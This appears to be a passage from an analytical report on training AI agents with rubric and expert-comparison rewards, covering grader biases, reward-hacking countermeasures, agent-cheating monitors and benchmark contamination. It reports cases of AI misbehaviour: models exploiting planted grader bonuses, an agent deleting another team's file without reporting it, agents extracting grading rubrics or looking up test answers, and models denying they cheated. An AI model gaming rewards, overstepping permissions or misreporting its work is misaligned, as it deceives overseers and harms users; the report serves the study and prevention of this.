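Listing what a memo should contain is easier than listing everything that could be wrong with it, which is also part of why the Remote Labor Index rejected rubrics. A yes-or-no criterion for correctness is also weak because an answer fails it with one false statement, and further false statements don't lower the grade. The original model met only 36% of the correctness criteria, so in most cases the policy could add a doubtful paragraph without losing any reward.

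The trained model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more statements, though a client would still have more errors to find. When its answers to a question met more of the criteria for including something, they tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a higher proportion of false claims (−0.01).

The judges' instructions probably exaggerated the preference for the original model, because judges were told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. On HealthBench's questions, the trained model's overall rating was only slightly lower than the original's (4.41 compared with 4.64). No doctors compared the answers, so we don't know whether they would prefer the shorter ones. In the study of research plans by Goel and colleagues, human experts preferred the trained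 model's work 70% of the time, but those plans were limited to 750 words. The safest conclusion is that the medical rubrics omitted faults that strong graders notice when told to look for them.

### When is better presentation real quality?

Policies often improve at formatting before harder things. In the training run that *Autorubric* describes, the model improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, and still failed some criteria about content and facts. These categories are rough because the team sorted the criteria by keyword. The gain may still have been useful, since the training requests contained detailed instructions and users who ask for a particular format want it. The answers also became a third shorter, so the model didn't raise its reward by padding them.

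The same run shows that a score can fall for reasons other than reward hacking. After its best point, the model's average score on held-out prompts dropped to 0.629, well below the 0.756 it had before training. These scores came from the training grader, and reward hacking makes that grader's scores rise, so something else had probably gone wrong. The earlier gain of 0.039 is also uncertain. When a second model graded new answers, the gain was only 0.023, which is small enough to be chance.

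GDPval offers better evidence that presentation can matter to professionals. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5 that raised its win rate with expert graders by five percentage points. Without the prompt, more than half of the model's PDFs contained black squares where characters had failed to display. The prompt eliminated the squares and raised the share of attempts in which the model looked at its own pages from 15% to 97%. Appearance accounts for only part of the gain, since the prompt also told the model to check its work against each instruction and keep its covering message to four sentences.

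Better presentation improves a document when it helps readers do something, such as find a deadline, understand a chart or print a page. Removing a black square that hides a word or enlarging a chart that is too small to read improves the document even if no fact or figure changes. But an extra summary box or a row of icons may make a report look more thorough without helping anyone use it.

Expert graders don't always separate presentation from substance. Claude Opus 4.1, the top model in the original GDPval results, was especially good at document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was especially good at following instructions and calculating correctly. A reward based on these comparisons would encourage both strengths, in proportion to how much the experts valued each.

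A designer can test whether a grader overvalues appearance by having it score two versions of a deliverable, one with an excellent layout and a serious error, and one that is plain but correct. If the grader scores the flawed version higher, training on its scores will probably teach the policy to work on layout when it should be checking figures.

A grader's bias may be especially easy to exploit when it favours something that usually accompanies good work. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in a grader by adding a bonus of 0.5 to the normal rubric reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a certain format or praise for itself. A small model trained on this reward learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. In one of the six, training with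 a bonus for self-praise lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

The model exploited features sooner if they were more common in good answers early in training. On instruction-following tasks, it began exploiting the bonus for particular words at about step 116, for format at step 301 and for self-praise at step 478. Wang and colleagues suggest that when good answers already often have a feature, ordinary training makes it more common, and the model then discovers the bonus. Six cases are too few to be confident of this, but if it is right, a model would exploit a grader that over-rewards tidy headings sooner than one that over-rewards something good professionals rarely do.

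### Better graders and earlier stopping

A stronger grader is the remedy with the clearest evidence. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, one judge's overall rating in medicine, made without the rubric, fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak grader and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in the best of these runs, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model. Each result comes from a single training run.

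Companies often choose a grader by price. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o mini to grade answers during training and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much, only for periodic checks. On science questions, the stronger grader's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell by about 22 points by step 600. By then, every answer ran to the length limit, and much of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists.

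To counter this, they removed a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step. All attempts at a question were graded on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards were comparable. A template that satisfies "well organised" therefore earns nothing for it at many steps, while an answer that is better in many respects still scores well. Between steps 400 and 600, removing half of the criteria raised the average score given by the stronger grader from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine.

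Removing criteria slowed the decline but didn't prevent it, and the best scores were similar with and without the change. In science, ordinary training stopped at its peak would have scored about 14 points higher than training with criteria removed did at step 600. In medicine, the peak of ordinary training was only about one point above the average for training with criteria removed over steps 400 to 600. Removing criteria is therefore most useful when nobody knows exactly when to stop. Periodic checks by a stronger grader, or the gap in the policy's own probabilities, could help find the best point to stop.

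### Better criteria

Penalizing faults is the most direct way to fix a rubric that mostly rewards additions. Mahmoud and colleagues recommend testing penalties but didn't test them. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing model-written criteria for common mistakes made no difference, which isn't encouraging. Penalties written by experts might do better, particularly if they applied to every false statement instead of only the first.

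A penalty also works only if the grader detects the fault. In a test of chatbot answers in *Autorubric*, Gemini 3 Flash identified 14 of the 20 answers that were too short but only 2 of the 14 that were too long. With that grader, a penalty for excessive length would rarely take effect. A designer could instead set a word limit for each task and enforce it with a program, which can count words exactly.

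Programs can check parts of many other criteria. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided the checking between a model and a program. For the lease memo, the model would copy out the cost of leaving early, and the program would compare it with $13,500. The model doesn't see the correct figure, so it can't fill it in when it's missing from the memo. If an answer fails an essential criterion, its reward is zero.

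Yu and colleagues tested this on questions about images and charts, with some answers written specifically to fool the grader. On those answers, the program reduced the share of criteria given false credit from 21.2% to 18.0%. On answers that never stated a conclusion, the share fell from 15.1% to 11.5%. Accuracy on ordinary answers was about 95% with or without the program, so a standard accuracy test would have missed the benefit. The remaining errors are frequent enough for a policy to exploit, and few criteria for a legal memo depend on a single value.

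Developers can find some gaps in a rubric before training begins. In *RubricArmor*, one model tries to write a poor answer that meets every criterion, and another revises the rubric so that the answer no longer passes. For example, if a rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, an answer that also places Paris in Asia would get full marks. After up to seven rounds, the rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go. The figure was 72.8% when the model wrote test answers without trying to beat the rubric, so the deliberate attempts helped. A company could also pay a lawyer to test a rubric by writing a bad memo that meets every criterion.

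Other gaps appear only once the policy starts to exploit them. In *AMARIS*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) revised rubrics during training. Models checked the policy's attempts for signs of reward hacking and other problems, recorded what they found, and used those findings to edit a rubric shared by all the questions. Most of this ran alongside training and made it about 5% longer, though it used 2.7 million tokens per step. The team compared four ways of handling the rubric.

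| Rubric used in training | GPQA Diamond (science) | HealthBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, never changed | 38.9 | 33.7 | 57.1 |
| Revised during training, without records of earlier steps | 39.1 | 33.9 | 57.4 |
| Revised during training, with records | 41.2 | 35.5 | 60.3 |
| Final version from an earlier run, never changed | 40.9 | 35.5 | 59.9 |

Revising the rubric from the latest attempts alone barely raised scores. When the revisions also drew on records of earlier problems and edits, scores rose by about two or three points, including on GPQA Diamond, where the correct answers are known and a lenient grader can't inflate the result. But a new run that used the finished rubric from the start did nearly as well, so most of the benefit came from having better criteria, not from changing them during the run.

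That would make it practical to involve experts. A company could do a short training run to discover how the policy exploits a rubric, have professionals repair the criteria, and train again from the beginning. It might have to repeat the process for a new model, which could find different weaknesses.

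## What do the grades leave out?

A grade for a finished deliverable usually doesn't show how much harm a bad answer would do, how the model would handle a vaguer request, or what it did while producing the file. If the reward doesn't depend on these things, a policy learns nothing about them, even when the expert graders make no mistakes.

### How bad is a loss?

When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-grade GPT-5's losses in GDPval, about 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", 26% were "bad" (unfit for use but not dangerous) and 48% were usable but weaker. The other 23% reversed the original judgment that GPT-5 had lost.

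GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%, and catastrophic losses made up no more than about 1.8% of its deliverables. The true share of dangerous work could be higher, because nobody re-graded the deliverables that won, and a well-presented report can win despite a dangerous error.

Even this low a rate of catastrophic mistakes could cancel the benefit of using the model. By the team's formula, which ignores such mistakes, trying GPT-5 first saves about $54 on a task that costs $361. If a reviewer missed one in ten catastrophic mistakes, about 0.18% of tasks would contain an uncaught one, and the saving would disappear if those mistakes cost $30,000 each on average.

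Two models with the same win rate can therefore differ greatly in the harm they do. The costs and results below are invented.

| Result | Cost of each | Model A, per 100 tasks | Model B, per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats the professional | $0 | 60 | 60 |
| Usable but weaker | $50 | 35 | 30 |
| Bad | $400 | 5 | 7 |
| Catastrophic | $50,000 | 0 | 3 |
| **Average cost per task** | | **$38** | **$1,543** |

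A reward for winning would score these models equally. Using the costs as a negative reward could fix this, but it works badly with GRPO. The next table shows the advantages for a group of four attempts, one with each result.

| Result | Reward for winning only | Reward is minus the cost | Reward of 3, 2, 1 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats the professional | +1.73 | +0.58 | +1.34 |
| Usable but weaker | −0.58 | +0.58 | +0.45 |
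| Bad | −0.58 | +0.57 | −0.45 |
| Catastrophic | −0.58 | −1.73 | −1.34 |

If rewards are based on dollar costs, the catastrophe costs so much that the other three attempts receive almost equal rewards, and training encourages the useless deliverable nearly as much as the winning one. Evenly spaced rewards distinguish the four results but understate the catastrophe, so a company would still need a separate limit on how often dangerous work may occur.

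Checking that limit takes a lot of grading because the events are rare. Reliably telling a model with a 1% rate from one with a 2% rate would take about 2,300 rated deliverables from each, or some 4,200 expert hours per model at GDPval's speed. Concentrating on tasks where dangerous mistakes are likely, such as setting drug doses, would require less grading. Second opinions would take little time if experts gave them only on work that a colleague had called catastrophic, and the 23% of overturned losses suggests that they are needed.

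### Vague requests and problems nobody mentioned

GDPval's requests are more precise than many that professionals receive. To see how much this precision helped, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Expert graders found that GPT-5 did worse on the shortened requests, and the model struggled to work out the missing context. The team used an earlier version of the public tasks, so the results aren't comparable with GDPval's main win rates.

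A model can recover some missing details by searching the files, but it can't discover that the client wanted two pages instead of ten if nobody wrote that down. A human professional would ask. Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents all give the system one fixed prompt and grade one set of outputs. A policy trained this way is therefore never rewarded for asking a good question.

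A training task could include a simulated client, played by another model that is given the missing details, and subtract a small penalty from the reward for each question. Suppose a memo earns 0.90 if it suits the client and 0.40 if it doesn't, and the policy guesses right half the time. Guessing earns 0.65 on average, while asking one question with a penalty of 0.02 earns 0.88. When the answer is already in the files, asking only lowers the reward by 0.02, so the policy would learn to look there first.

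Sometimes the request is clear but leaves out the most important problem. Surge AI built DAYJOB: Tax around such cases. Its 50 assignments have a median of 30 files each, including tax returns, contracts, payroll records and a photograph of a handwritten receipt. In one, a company that services industrial silos assumes it operates only in Alabama, but its crews worked in five states, according to its dispatch log, and it may owe tax there. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of the time, where passing means meeting at least 95% of the criteria. The criteria also cover calculations and supporting evidence, so the low score doesn't show how often models failed to raise a hidden issue.

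The client selling her condo is a clearer case. In five attempts each, OpenAI's Astra never mentioned the deadline that could cost her the tax break, and Anthropic's Opus always did. GRPO could not have learned anything on this point from either set of attempts. With more attempts, Astra might eventually mention the deadline, but written feedback like that which Mehta and colleagues used in distillation would probably be quicker, since it can identify what the model missed.

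Under the pass mark, an agent could also miss two criteria on a task with 40 and still pass. One of the two could be the deadline, unless meeting the deadline were a blocking criterion.

Rewarding a policy for raising issues could also teach it to warn about everything, much as the medical model in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues learned to add disclaimers. Pairing each task with one that needs no warning would discourage this. In a second version of the silo assignment, the dispatch log would show work only in Alabama, and an agent that still warned about taxes in other states would lose credit.

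### What happened before the file was finished

A good spreadsheet can come from an agent that copied the answer, skipped the checks it was supposed to make or opened files it had no permission to read. An expert who sees only the spreadsheet can't tell whether the agent did any of these things.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A grader that measured only the free space would have given it full marks.

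| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of models with similar rates is uncertain, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers but pays for the public ones itself.

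Agents may also try to steal the grading materials. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a METR report in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of a programming evaluation, using elaborate methods to extract the grading rubric from the testing software. A company that trains on expert-written rubrics therefore has to store them where the model can't reach them with its tools.

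Asking the agent what it did isn't enough. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most would not admit to cheating when asked.

To grade conduct, a company would need a full record of the agent's actions, a written statement of what it was allowed to do, and a grader to compare the two. The UK AI Security Institute used a model to read each agent's reasoning and actions and flag any step that went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. Its researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cases of cheating that people had found by hand. They treat the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

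Researchers disagree about how far to trust such monitors. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a model was very good at spotting unambiguous cheating on programming problems, and that extra hidden tests added little. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) considers both model graders and human inspection potentially unreliable, and builds shortcuts into tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. The same method would work for office tasks, where a designer could add a payroll folder that the agent has no reason to open and log every access to it. A program could also compare the sources a memo cites with the pages the agent opened, which would expose some invented citations.

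False alarms become a bigger problem as a policy cheats less. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If the policy cheats as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash did, 97% of the flags are correct. If it cheats as rarely as GPT-6.2 Astra, only 13% are correct, and a penalty for every flag would mostly punish honest work. A second check on each flag would then be worthwhile. The policy might also learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses, so the company should keep another monitor out of training and use it only for audits.

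When agents work in teams, rejecting a cheat at the end may be too late. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Among those that saw a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected, 34% still did. These agents were reacting to what they read rather than being trained, but a training run in which agents share their work could produce many more cheats in the same way. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record would be safer than labeling them.

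### When the professional is wrong

Comparisons with a human deliverable assume that the deliverable is a sensible standard. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), a study for Mercor, tested that assumption for accounting. Twelve licensed accountants, with about five and a half years' experience on average, worked on four month-end tasks that involved finding the right numbers in a company's files, doing the calculations and producing a table. They scored about 37% on average, and most attempts took 30 minutes to three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes.

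The tasks favoured the model. The task writers had originally designed them to make AI systems fail, with details so easy to overlook and so dependent on one another that one missed number could ruin the score. They expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%. The accountants also had no colleagues to consult and no prior knowledge of the company. The study shows that one professional working alone can be a poor source of correct answers to a long, detailed task, but it doesn't show that 63% of an accountant's normal work is wrong.

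A mistake in a reference deliverable can do lasting damage in training. If the professional forgot a $4,000 expense and reported costs of $96,000 instead of $100,000, and a model writes the rubric from this deliverable, every correct attempt will lose credit. Strong models can help find such mistakes. If most of a policy's attempts agree with one another but not with the reference, an expert should check the reference before training continues. The attempts could share a mistake, so their agreement alone isn't a reason to change the reference.

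A model also learns less from comparisons when it nearly always wins. If each attempt had an independent 95% chance of beating the professional, about two-thirds of groups of eight attempts would contain only wins. Claude Opus 5 would have learned nothing from such comparisons on Mercor's four tasks.

Some tasks leave little room to beat a good professional. One correct two-line email, for example, can only tie with another. Brand and Burnham give this as a reason to count GDPval's wins and ties together. In early 2026 the leading model on GDPval, GPT-5.2 Pro, won 60% of the time and tied 14%. If training rewards a policy only for winning, it may favour additions that the grader notices but the client doesn't need.

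Once experts usually prefer a model's deliverables to a professional's, they could correct the model's work instead of comparing the two. An expert would edit each deliverable until it was fit to sign, and the reward would depend on how serious the corrections were. A report with one wrong figure would then score lower than the same report without the mistake, even if both were better than the professional's.

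Barton expects evaluations to move towards work that one person couldn't do alone, and notes that some tasks already take several experts tens of hours to build. Much of this work will have no human deliverable to compare with, so graders will have to check parts of the result, such as whether the accounts balance and whether each figure matches its source.

### Work that no task covers

O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, breaks occupations down into tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GDPval's 220 public tasks cover 208 of the 1,470 tasks O*NET lists for GDPval's occupations, or 14%. They cover more of O*NET's broader categories, including 71% of its skills and 63% of its general work activities. But a policy trained on "analysing data" in one setting could still be unable to do it in another.

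Much of the work that the grades leave out produces no file to grade, or depends on things that are hard to include in a test. GDPval excludes tasks that require proprietary software, personal information, extensive unwritten knowledge or communication with other people. O*NET's list of tasks for lawyers includes drafting contracts, presenting evidence in court and supervising legal assistants. A reward based on documents could improve a policy's drafting without teaching it anything about presenting evidence or supervising assistants.

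Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* looks at 29 evaluations. Mercor used a model to match their prompts to O*NET tasks, and counted a task as covered if at least five prompts matched it. By this measure, the evaluations together cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%, and 208 of 923 occupations have at least one covered task. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

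These figures probably understate coverage, since Mercor left out many evaluations, including those that leading models have nearly mastered, and limited the number from each field. The figures also include physical jobs that no office agent could do. The gaps within office work are more relevant to training. The evaluations cover many of the tasks lawyers do but hardly any that legal secretaries or court clerks do, although AI could affect all three jobs to a similar degree.

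Training can help with work that its tasks don't cover. The version of GLM-4.7 that Applied Compute trained on law, consulting and finance also improved on medical questions. But without an evaluation of court clerks' work, nobody could tell whether such a model had become better or worse at it.

### Why training on a test spoils it

An evaluation's score is useful because it predicts how a model will do on tasks it hasn't seen. Suppose a model can do half of all tax assignments, and a company trains it on 40 of the 100 tasks in a test until it has memorized the answers. It will score 70%, by getting those 40 right and half of the other 60. But it will still get only half of its next clients' assignments right, so the score will be misleading even if experts grade every deliverable perfectly.

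This can happen even if a model doesn't memorise answers, because it can learn that a particular expert always wants a summary table, or that the rubrics usually reward three warnings. A company that divides tasks between training and testing should therefore keep tasks on the same side of the split if they come from the same expert or share files.

Public tasks can also end up in training data by accident, which is why Gray Swan keeps its test items private. Brand and Burnham report that all 480 APEX-Agents tasks were public as of February 2026, compared with 220 of GDPval's 1,320 and 10 of the Remote Labor Index's 240. An agent with web access can also look up published answers during the test. MIRI describes Anthropic's discovery that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which evaluation it was taking, then found and decoded the answers online.

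Some tasks get easier because time passes. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of GDPval's public tasks assume a date that is now in the past. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a newer model can look up what happened.

OpenAI could check for leaks by comparing a model's win rate on the 220 public tasks with its win rate on the 1,100 unpublished ones. Experts rated the public tasks slightly harder (3.32 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for the full set), so the comparison should also include a model trained before the tasks were published. If only the newer model did much better on the public tasks, it had probably seen them. The margin of error on the gap would be about seven percentage points, so the comparison could miss a small leak.

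A company can make a test's results unreliable without training on the test. If it saves ten equally good versions of a policy and picks the one with the best win rate on 220 tasks, that version will look about five points better than it is, assuming that luck affects each version independently. The company should use one set of tasks to choose the version and another to report its score.

Even a private test eventually needs replacing. GDPval's public tasks are worth about $398 each at median wages, so the professional work for 220 new tasks would cost roughly $88,000, about half of what experts would charge to grade one model on them. Writing and reviewing the tasks would cost extra.
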